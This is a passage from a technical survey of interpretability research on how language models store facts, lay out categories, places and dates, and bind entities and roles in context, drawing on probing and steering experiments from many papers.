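stores both facts. If the keys have length one and are perpendicular, then Mk₁ = o₁(k₁ · k₁) + o₂(k₂ · k₁) = o₁. With many facts the keys are only roughly perpendicular, and the other facts add some noise. Methods that edit a fact by changing one matrix rely on this picture.

The keys can be random, so the vector for France need not contain anything about Paris. A probe trained on other countries then could not recover Paris from it. If facts are stored only in the weights, it is therefore hard to explain why linear maps work on new subjects. Storing facts this way also requires the number of weights to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

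The geometric account of Ravfogel and colleagues instead puts the facts in the subject's vector, from which a small MLP selects the one it needs. For N subjects and R relations, their proof shows that vectors with

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

dimensions are enough. Each relation gets a block of 6 log₂ N entries, all 1 or −1, and one more number identifies the requested relation. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d is 6 × 16 × 12 + 1 = 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 dimensions, while doubling the number of relations almost doubles the total.

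To select block j, the MLP gives every block ℓ a penalty p = 2|ℓ − j| and replaces each entry v by

max(0, v − p) − max(0, −v − p).

In the requested block, p is zero, so the formula returns v unchanged. In every other block, p is at least 2, so both terms are zero. The sum over all blocks is therefore the requested code. The MLP contains no facts, but the total number of parameters is still similar to that of an associative memory, with most of them in the subjects' vectors instead of the weights.

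Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see which solution they learned. When training could adjust the subjects' vectors, 128 dimensions were enough for 16 relations, far fewer than the proof requires. When the vectors were fixed at random values, the transformers needed 512. Linear probes on the adjustable vectors recovered the answers for new subjects almost perfectly, while probes on the fixed vectors did no better than chance.

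The strongest evidence is the test in which a frozen network answered questions about entirely new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues first fitted a matrix for each relation that reads the answer from a subject's vector. They then gave each subject a new vector, the shortest one from which these matrices would read the new answers. The test worked only for networks trained with adjustable vectors. A network trained with fixed vectors scored near chance, as we would expect if its weights had stored the old facts.

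Pretrained models contain some of the same structure. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to map a subject's state directly to the unembedding vector of the answer. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 means it always ranks second. For facts about people, the average score over five models rose from 0.44 before the first layer to 0.69 at the best layer. Results varied widely between relations. In three of the models, the probes were right about 85% of the time for the language a person speaks, but only 30% to 40% of the time for place of birth.

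The two accounts may both be right. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the early and middle layers look up facts in the weights and add them to the subject's state, and that later parts of the model select the relevant one. A relation would then be linear to the extent that this lookup makes its answer prominent in the state. If the model looks up a star's constellation only after it has read the question, the answer could be correct without being linearly readable from the star's state. This would explain high accuracy alongside low causality, but nobody has shown that it happens.

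### Questions that take several steps

The geometric account requires x's vector to store much more information for questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". If a model answers these by selection alone, the vector must contain an answer for every possible chain of relations. With 16 relations, there are 256 chains of two steps and 65,536 of four.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways a k-layer transformer can answer k-step questions. In one, the vectors hold every chain, so their dimension is proportional to Rᵏ log N. In the other, the vectors stay small, but each layer needs an MLP with width proportional to NR, enough for a lookup table of all the facts. A counting argument shows that a model cannot keep both the vectors and the weights small, although it does not settle the case of vectors of intermediate size.

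If the model writes down the intermediate answers, which is known as chain-of-thought, one layer and a dimension of the order of R log N + k are enough for any number of steps. Once it has written the wife's name, her vector supplies the facts about her, including who her mother is.

Experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions fit this prediction. With written steps and adjustable vectors, accuracy was close to perfect even for four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, it fell sharply with more steps and relations. However, these networks had only one layer, while the constructions without written steps use one layer per step, so having too few layers may explain part of the drop.

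A relation may also be non-linear because the model finds the answer through an intermediate person or place. The answer may then be absent from the original subject's state, and a map computed from that state could not extract it. Two relations can therefore each be linear even though the model has no linear map for their combination.

### Invented answers about unknown entities

An affine map gives an output for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues hypothesised that models are therefore more likely to invent answers when a relation is linear. They made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a star called "Bolo-03459", and asked four models about them. They counted a refusal as correct and any specific answer as a hallucination. They scored each relation's linearity by how much closer their regression maps brought real subjects to the corresponding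 objects.

| Model | Average hallucination rate | Correlation with linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 |

All four models invented more answers for the more linear relations. The correlation was also 0.58 in a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters. When the models were wrong about real subjects, their answers were more likely to be of the right kind, such as an actual country, if the relation was more linear (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, the models more often made up names, such as "Golan Vekstein" as the chief executive of a fictitious company.

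The linearity score may partly measure how similar a relation's answers are. A map that sent every star to the average of all constellations would bring the output much closer to the correct constellation. This could explain why star constellations score 0.92, even though their causality in OLMo-7B was only 44%. The hallucination rates correlated with faithfulness too, at 0.53 to 0.83, but common default answers also raise faithfulness.

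The number of plausible answers may also be a confounder, since a continent is easier to guess than a father's name. Lu and colleagues controlled for the distribution of answers in six ways. Linearity remained a significant predictor in five of them, but not when they controlled for the effective number of answers, which gives rare answers less weight (p = 0.088). They also had no data on how often the relations appeared in the models' training text, so frequency could explain both the linearity and the readiness to answer.

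The instructions had a much larger effect than the relation. The results in the table come from a prompt that asked for a single short phrase. When the prompt told the models to answer only if they knew, the rate fell to zero in Gemma and Qwen, almost zero in Llama and 3.9% in Mistral. A linear relation therefore doesn't force a model to invent an answer. To test whether it contributes, researchers would have to change the hidden state of an invented subject in the directions the map uses, and check whether the model switches between answering and refusing.

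## Are categories, places and dates laid out linearly?

A dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. If a model has a direction for each of these categories, the directions can't be independent, because making a text more likely to mention a mammal also makes it more likely to mention an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out which arrangement of vectors at a model's last layer would be consistent with such a hierarchy.

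### A subcategory as an addition to its parent

Park and colleagues' earlier work covered contrasts such as male and female, defined by word pairs like "king" and "queen". "Animal" has no such counterpart, so they instead require that adding its vector to the final hidden state makes animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of a mammal word and a bird word.

Adding a vector v to the hidden state changes each word's score by the dot product of v with that word's unembedding vector. The odds of "dog" against "owl" therefore stay the same only if both words have exactly the same dot product with v. With a suitable choice of origin, words for anything other than animals have a dot product of zero.

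Suppose the word vectors are dog (2, 1), owl (2, −4) and stone (0, 0). The vector (2, 0) can represent "animal", because its dot product is 4 with both dog and owl and 0 with stone. The vector (2, 1) can represent "mammal", because its dot product is 5 with dog and 0 with owl and stone. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it. Park and colleagues proved that whenever such vectors exist and have the right lengths, a subcategory's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular vector. The difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors is also perpendicular to the animal vector.

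A set of alternatives then forms a shape called a polytope, with one corner for each alternative. Mammals, birds and fish form a triangle, and a fourth alternative makes it a tetrahedron.

Park and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2B lays out categories linearly, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They whitened the unembedding vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the remaining members also scored close to 0.

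Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.1, but changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06. The latter change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so the odds for a particular reptile and mammal could still shift noticeably. The last layer's scores are dot products, so anyone can calculate these changes from the word vectors without running the model. The changes therefore check the geometry but give no separate evidence about how the model arrives at its predictions.

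### Would random vectors look the same?

Chance could explain much of this, as with Park and colleagues' earlier results, because two random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the geometry of categories is therefore trivial. They found the same patterns where none should exist. Joy and sadness looked perpendicular, although they are opposites. Nonsense categories, each containing about 100 random objects, formed a polytope, and so did the animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained word vectors.

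Whitening adds to the problem. In a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, whitening can make all six token vectors perpendicular, whatever the model has learned. Suppose an invented category "blegg" contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a. In the first three coordinates, the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0), and the vector for "blegg" is the average of its members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the vector for "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the invented hierarchy passes the test perfectly. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the members, which points in the same direction as the average but is too long to give a dot product of zero here.) Gemma has about 256,000 tokens for its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can make its token vectors only roughly perpendicular.

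Kiho Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness did not include a vector for joy. Estimating vectors for both emotions from the critics' word lists gave a cosine similarity of 0.22. Park also pointed to new controls that address the larger objection, in a revised version of the paper.

One control replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between (child − parent) and the parent was close to zero with the true parents but far from zero with random ones. If high dimensionality alone explained the near-zero cosines, the replacement should have made no difference. When the child and parent vectors are unrelated, perpendicular and of length one, the dot product of (child − parent) with the parent is −1, and the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The cosine is zero only if the child's component along the parent equals the parent vector.

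Shuffling the word vectors was a harder test. The shuffled data passed at first because the words for mammals are also words for animals, so the two estimates share data and come out perpendicular for the same reason as "lant" and "blegg". Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so that a child category's words were no longer all included in its parent's. The shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero.

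The result for parents and children therefore holds, at least in part, despite the objection. Words in a category share a component that can also be found using a different sample of words from that category. Related categories such as mammals and birds also had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. The polytopes are much weaker evidence. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, so the shape is little evidence unless the words also cluster at its corners, and Park acknowledges that they are somewhat dispersed.

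### A hierarchy from word counts

Even when hierarchical structure is real, it may not come from anything the model does with hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often. Word2vec vectors depend on these co-occurrences, so the vectors should reflect the hierarchy.

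They proved that the main directions of variation in the vectors should separate the large branches of a hierarchy first and smaller ones later. One example is a hierarchy of the words "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". If a normalised measure of co-occurrence is 1 for a word with itself and halves with each step through the hierarchy, the split between the plant and animal branches accounts for a variance of 1.5, and the split between birds and fish for 0.75. The broad split has a larger variance because six words differ along it instead of two.

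Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, across many 15-word hierarchies sampled from WordNet. They also computed vectors using only a fitted curve for how co-occurrence declines with distance, and the step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent. Park and colleagues had derived the geometry from what a concept vector should do when added to a hidden state. If word statistics produce it anyway, finding it doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for categories. However, the theory doesn't cover how transformers learn, and the tests left out words with several meanings.

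Many concept directions in the middle layers are also not perpendicular. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from antonyms, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, without whitening the states. If the directions had been perpendicular, any three dimensions would have explained about 9% of their variance. The first three explained more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. The angles between the directions closely matched the correlations between people's ratings of 360 words on the same scales. Steering a word towards "beautiful" also shifted the model's ratings of it on other scales, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions.

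### Reading the parent in the middle layers

A category such as "baseball player" contains names like Babe Ruth, which have no single unembedding vector. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases by adapting Chanin and colleagues' method for turning relation maps into directions. The maps lead from a child's hidden state to its parent's, so each parent gets its own direction. In "Tokyo is part of", Tokyo is the child and Japan is the parent. Japan's own parent is Eastern Asia.

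They tested four models on five domains, using only facts that each model got right in a multiple-choice test. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They scored accuracy and causality as Chanin and colleagues did, counting an edit as successful if it made a chosen new parent more likely than the old one.

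| Domain | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Causality, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 14B | Causality, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Shuffling the parents within a domain and level reduced accuracy to below 0.02 in every model, so the directions do more than separate specific things from general ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, random edits of the same size almost never succeeded (0.0014). But the new parent became the model's top answer in only 31% of cases, compared with 1% before the edit. In Qwen3 14B, the edits for organisms mostly failed even though the parents were easy to read.

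Accuracy and causality in Llama 3.1 8B were highest when Sakata and colleagues kept the map's 150 to 250 strongest directions, out of more than 4,000 dimensions. They found this range by trying different values on the test data, so it is only a rough estimate of how many dimensions the information occupies.

The directions that change predictions differ between domains. A single map for all domains and levels had an accuracy of 0.66 and a causality of 0.36. Fitting one map per domain raised these to 0.72 and 0.51, while fitting one per level, shared across domains, raised them only to 0.69 and 0.38. A map fitted on one domain could often identify parents in another, but edits based on it were much less successful. Proietti and Lenci found a similar pattern for parts, where vehicles, birds and buildings each had their own direction.

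The arrangement inside each domain's subspace was nevertheless similar. To compare domains without matching countries with professions, Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology. This method grows a ball around every point and records the sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for pairs of hierarchical domains, and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline of random vectors or ordinary text. The method compares only the overall pattern of clusters and loops, so a small distance doesn't show that two hierarchies have corresponding branches.

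If the model followed a hierarchy, an edit that moves Tokyo from Japan to France should also move it to Western Europe and to Europe. After such edits in Llama 3.1 8B, the new country overtook the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. The continent changed about twice as often as the country, so in many cases the model can't have inferred the continent from the new country. The edit may simply have made the city more European. When the edit moved a city to another country on the same continent, such as from Japan to China, the continent stayed the top answer 85% of the time.

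### Up and down the hierarchy

Sakata and colleagues tested only the step from child to parent. Linguists call the step from a word to a more general one ("dog" to "animal") hypernymy, and the reverse hyponymy. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared the two, along with synonymy and antonymy, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes to detect each relation. To find the features involved, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

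Hypernymy ("a dog is an animal") was encoded redundantly, so removing features did little to suppress it. Hyponymy ("one kind of animal is a dog") depended on a more compact set of features and was easier to disrupt. A feature may therefore be relevant even if removing it has little effect, since other features may carry the same information. A test of one relation also may not predict the result for the other, even though both express the same fact.

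In all three models antonyms were the easiest relation to detect and synonyms the hardest, and the signals were strongest in the middle layers. Diera and Scherp also replaced selected features with those from other inputs. This reliably changed the probes' readings in Llama but had weak or unstable effects in the smaller models. Even in Llama, this is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answer would be.

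### Coordinates and dates

Places and dates vary continuously, so researchers read them with regression instead of sorting them into classes. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark set the pattern in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places and of dated people, works and events through Llama-2 models with seven to 70 billion parameters, and saved the hidden state of each name's last token. With these states as the rows of a matrix A, and the coordinates or dates in Y, they chose the weights W that minimise

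‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. The resulting linear probes could predict where a place is or when an event happened for names that were not used to fit them.

*More than Correlation* (2023) reports similar results for DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with predicted positions for large cities in the United States, Britain, China and Japan. It also reports low error for probes trained on the distances between places, and presents this as stronger evidence that the models have learned the geometry of the world. But the distance results add little to the coordinate results, because the distance between two places can be calculated from their coordinates.

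A linear probe can fit cities' coordinates well even if the hidden states contain nothing like a map. Suppose one country has cities at longitudes 0° and 4°, and another has cities at 136° and 140°. If the hidden states contain only the country, the probe can learn to output 2° for the first and 138° for the second. Every prediction is wrong by 2°, yet the probe explains 99.9% of the variance in longitude, because nearly all of it lies between the countries. The geographic layout comes from the probe, which assigns each country a number. Sakata and colleagues found that cities' hidden states in newer models do contain the country in a linearly readable form. Researchers can check whether a probe relies only on the country by leaving whole countries out of the fitting, or by testing whether the probe puts the cities within one country in the right order.

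A probe that passed these tests would show only that the information can be read from the model's representations. To show that the model uses a map, researchers would have to shift its representation of a city eastwards along the probe's direction and ask questions that depend on longitude, such as which of two cities sees the sun rise first. The answers should all change consistently with the size of the shift. If only the country's name changed, the direction would be encoding a label rather than a position. A flat map would also fail near the 180° meridian, where neighbouring islands can have longitudes of 179° and −179°.

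In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions that the text itself describes, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They trained probes on the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to recognise six relations, including "above", "left" and "behind". Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly, but each sentence contains the relation's name, so a probe can succeed by detecting that word.

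A model of space should also combine relations, so that "above" plus "left" gives "diagonally above and left". Tehenan and colleagues added the average states for pairs of relations and compared each sum with the average state for the combined relation. At layer 24, the mean cosine similarity for the four diagonals was only 0.40. It rose to 0.99 when they first reduced the states to a few principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. The higher figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reduction discards most of the ways in which the vectors could differ.

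They also added the directions to the hidden states and checked whether the output changed to the intended relation. An output counted as correct if its wording matched the relation, so steering towards "above" could succeed just by making the word "above" more likely. A better test would state that the cup is above the table and the lamp is above the cup, change one of these relations inside the model, and ask where the lamp is relative to the table.

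## How do models keep track of who is related to whom?

"Ann hired Bob" and "Bob hired Ann" contain the same words but describe different events. If a model represented each sentence as the sum of its directions for "Ann", "Bob" and "hired", the two sums would be identical, because addition ignores order. The binding problem is the task of encoding which attribute or role belongs to which entity. A model can learn the capital of France during training, but a pairing like who hired whom may be new to it, so it has to work that out from the text.

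### Giving each role its own directions

Suppose hidden states have four numbers, with (1, 0, 0, 0) for Ann and (0, 1, 0, 0) for Bob. If we ignore "hired", which adds the same vector to both sentences, the plain sum is (1, 1, 0, 0) for both "Ann hired Bob" and "Bob hired Ann".

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, surveyed ways to preserve the order. One is to multiply each vector by a matrix for its role before adding:

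r = Ax + By,

where x is the employer and y is the employee. Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B move its first two numbers to the last two places. "Ann hired Bob" is then (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Bob hired Ann" is (0, 1, 1, 0). The dot product with (0, 0, 0, 1) is 1 if Bob is the employee and 0 if Ann is. The representation is still a sum of directions, but each person now has one direction per role.

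The two roles can share the same coordinates. If A and B are random rotations of a large space, the directions for one role are nearly perpendicular to those for the other. Using two roles increases the number of features from m to 2m, which makes readings noisier. But by the bound of Garg and colleagues, the increase requires few extra dimensions, because no more features are active at once than in a plain sum of the two people's vectors.

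Tensor product binding, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, multiplies every number in x by every number in y instead of adding the two vectors. The results go in a table, written xyᵀ. If Ann's vector is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1), the table for "Ann hired Bob" has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The table for "Bob hired Ann" has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying the "Ann hired Bob" table by Bob's vector gives (1, 0), which is Ann's vector, so we can recover who hired him.

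This method needs far more space, because the table has 16.8 million entries for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Practical versions compress the table back to the original size, but the compressed table can still contain m² features, one for each pair. If Ann and Bob have ten active features each, 100 products are active, compared with 20 features with role matrices. Wattenberg and Viégas found mixed evidence that real networks use tensor products. Role matrices fit transformers better, because an attention head also multiplies what it copies by a matrix before adding it to another token's state.

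But role-specific directions can mislead researchers. A sparse autoencoder would probably list "Ann as employer" and "Ann as employee" as two unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. In their example, a layer adds information about the previous token to each token's state. If v is the direction for toxic content, the state contains v when the current word is toxic and Av when the previous word was. A probe trained on harmless words at the end of prompts might find only Av. If the next word depends mostly on v, subtracting Av will barely reduce the output's toxicity, even though the probe predicts toxicity well.

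### Labels for what belongs together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts that say which country's capital each person lives in, such as France for Alice and Thailand for Bob. They then asked LLaMA-30b which city one of the two people lived in. They proposed that the model gives "Alice" and "France" matching labels, and gives "Bob" and "Thailand" another matching pair. They call these labels binding identifiers. In their account, the model adds the identifiers to the hidden states as vectors:

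state of the k-th person = f(person) + b(k),
state of the k-th country = g(country) + c(k).

The vectors b(k) and c(k) depend on the pair's place in the list but not on which person or country is in the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose identifier matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt replaced the hidden states of "France" with those of the first country in a different text. The model then placed Alice in the new country's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. So the state of "France" contains the country and a label, but nothing specific to Alice. Swapping the positions the model assigns to the two countries' tokens made little difference, so the label is not simply a token's position.

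They then tested whether the identifiers are additive. They averaged the difference between the states of second and first countries over 500 samples, which should cancel out the countries themselves and leave c(2) − c(1). They added this vector to the first country's states and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two identifiers. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text.

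| Identifiers exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets restored the answers because the labels matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The identifiers also worked across tasks. With three pairs, vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for vectors from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing. The method worked better in larger models, but it didn't work for every kind of text. In a multiple-choice task, Tulu-13b stored each option and its letter together in one state instead of giving them matching identifiers.

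All these tasks paired things of different kinds, such as people and countries. With two people, Ann and Bob, a shared identifier shows that they belong to the same event, but not which one hired the other. To represent that, a model would still need something like role-specific directions.

### Matching requires multiplication

A label can be added to a state linearly, but checking whether two labels match requires a nonlinear operation. If the two pairs are labelled +1 and −1, a person and a country belong to the same pair when the product of their labels is +1. As with the Othello discs, no weighted sum can replace that product.

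Attention heads can compute such products. A head takes the dot product of a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and softmax turns these scores into weights. Suppose a question about Bob produces the query (0, 5), and the keys for France and Thailand are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 0 and 5, so Thailand gets 99.3% of the weight. The head then copies a weighted average of the two countries' states, multiplied by a fixed matrix. This copying would be linear if the weights were fixed, but they depend on products of two states and on the softmax, so selecting the right country is non-linear.

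Feng and Steinhardt suggested that attention heads compare identifiers in this way, but did not locate the heads. Their experiments with artificial identifiers support the idea. Combinations of known identifier vectors worked as new identifiers, provided the identifiers of the two pairs were far enough apart. When they were close together, LLaMA-13b's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

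A linear probe on one country's state could therefore recover that country's label, but not whether the country is Bob's, because that also depends on Bob's label. Wattenberg and Viégas add that such labels may have no meaning outside a particular text, so methods that search for meaningful directions could miss them.

### Three ways to find an entity

Earlier experiments mostly used short lists, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They copied the hidden state of a prompt's last token into another prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

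For example, the original prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The answer after copying reveals what the state contained:

- "Jam" means it contained a position, since Ann comes second in the other prompt and Joe, who loves jam, comes second in the original.
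- "Ale" means it contained the name "Ann", which the model then looked up in the original prompt.
- "Pie" means it contained a pointer to the word "pie" itself.

The models used position, names and pointers. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. In the middle, the model relied more on names and pointers. It used names mainly when the answer came last in its group, and pointers mainly when the answer came first. Attention only passes information forward, so in "Tim loves tea", for example, the state of "Tim" cannot contain "tea".

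To check whether the copied state contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the other prompt to "cod", which didn't appear in the original. The model answered "cod" only when they copied the state from one layer later, by which point the model had already retrieved the word.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the model's choices by adding three scores for each candidate. One was a bell curve around the indicated position, and the others were bonuses for the candidates that the name and the pointer selected. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical, these predictions scored 0.95. The older account, in which position alone selects one candidate, scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for giving all candidates equal probability.

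The positional signal may be the same as Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers, which also depend on a pair's place in the list. If neighbouring pairs have similar identifiers, the blurring in the middle of the list would be another case of identifiers that are too similar to tell apart.

The model also seems to look up a pairing each time the pairing is needed. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested texts in which two objects each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. At an object's own token, probes read its colours only slightly better than those of the other object. This advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. A probe on one token may therefore find almost no trace of a pairing that the model can still retrieve from the original sentence.

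### A second set of directions for the previous entity

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found what look like echo features in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained a probe that could use several sets of directions for the same traits. One set read the current character's trait, and another read the previous character's trait from the same hidden state. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The similarities between traits also differed between the sets, so the second set is not just a rotated copy of the first, unlike in Wattenberg and Viégas's idealised example.

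To test whether the model uses these directions, Bogdan and Lindsey copied hidden states between prompts containing lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Changing the information about Alice in Bob's sentence affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on whether the model reported that someone was tall or whom it named as tall. For those questions, the model used the states in Alice's own sentence. So a probe on Bob's sentence can correctly detect that Alice is tall, but editing the information it detects has little effect on whom the model names as tall. Wattenberg and Viégas warned about this mismatch between predicting and controlling.

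In some sentences, one word is part of two relationships, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Several large open models, including Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B, often failed to say who prepares or consumes what. A model that encoded only one relationship for each object and guessed the other would be right 75% of the time. Most models were almost perfect when each relationship had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded with the combined sentences too, but how they do this is unknown.

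### More pairs, more mistakes

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs of nouns and actions small open models can keep track of. They gave each model a list of nouns, each paired with an action word, and then asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which accuracy falls to halfway between its single-pair level and chance. Across 11 models with up to three billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about 77%.

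Capacity depended on more than model size. In a broader test, Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters all had capacities of three to six pairs, while a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters reached the test's maximum of 24. These results are weak evidence about the limits of today's strongest models, which are much larger.

Errors increase quickly when a task needs several pairs at once. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on such tasks fell from above 90% to zero as the text grew from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, while accuracy at retrieving a single item fell only gradually. One explanation is that the errors compound. If a model retrieves each pair correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all of 20 pairs right only 12% of the time.

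The model may also find the right item but fail to retrieve its identity. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models on the N-back task, which asks whether the current letter is the same as the one N places earlier. Concentrating attention on the right letter barely helped, but suppressing the identities of the other letters improved performance in nearly every condition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead found that the signal for where to look was blurred, so models may fail at different steps on different tasks.

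Linear probes can sometimes recover the correct answer from a model's hidden state even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question. With eight pairs in the prompt, the probes identified the right action in about 32% of the cases the models got wrong, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the listed actions.

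They then moved the hidden state towards the probe's answer whenever the model gave a different answer. With six pairs, this raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, but it also made 3% to 36% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model. So the result of matching can be linear, and useful for correcting the model, even though matching itself is not linear.

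### Questions that take two steps

A model can name the mother of a book's author by first identifying the author and then recalling the author's mother, or by going directly from the book to the answer. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied 18 tasks of this form, y = g(f(x)). One task goes from a book to its author to the author's birth year, and another goes from a word to its antonym to the antonym's Spanish translation. The prompts gave ten examples of starting points and answers, without the step in between.

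Models often failed the combined task even when they could do both steps. When Llama 3 3B got both steps right, it still got the combination wrong in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Across four representative tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion. Models that reason in writing before answering did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

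Linear maps for the separate steps don't solve this problem. If the output of one affine map could serve as the input of the next, the two would combine into a single affine map:

W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)s + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

But the maps that Hernandez and colleagues computed go from a subject's state in a middle layer to a final state that predicts a word, so the first map's output is not the kind of vector the second map takes as input. A single map from the subject to the combined answer avoids this problem, but the subject's vector must then contain that answer, and Ravfogel and colleagues showed how much space that can take.

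To find out which route Llama 3 3B took, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the unembedding step after every layer and checked how highly the intermediate answer ranked. The English antonym nearly always appeared in the intermediate layers when the model translated antonyms into Spanish, but the director almost never appeared when the model gave the birth year of a film's director. Across all tasks, 82% of examples clearly showed either a strong signal for an intermediate answer or almost none. The route was only weakly related to accuracy.

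They also checked whether the model used the intermediate answer. They had the model translate a word's antonym into German and took the hidden state in which the antonym was most visible. They then inserted that state while the model was translating a different word's antonym into Spanish. The Spanish translation of the inserted antonym became more likely, so the later layers used the antonym. Its German translation also became more likely, so the state also contained something about the German task.

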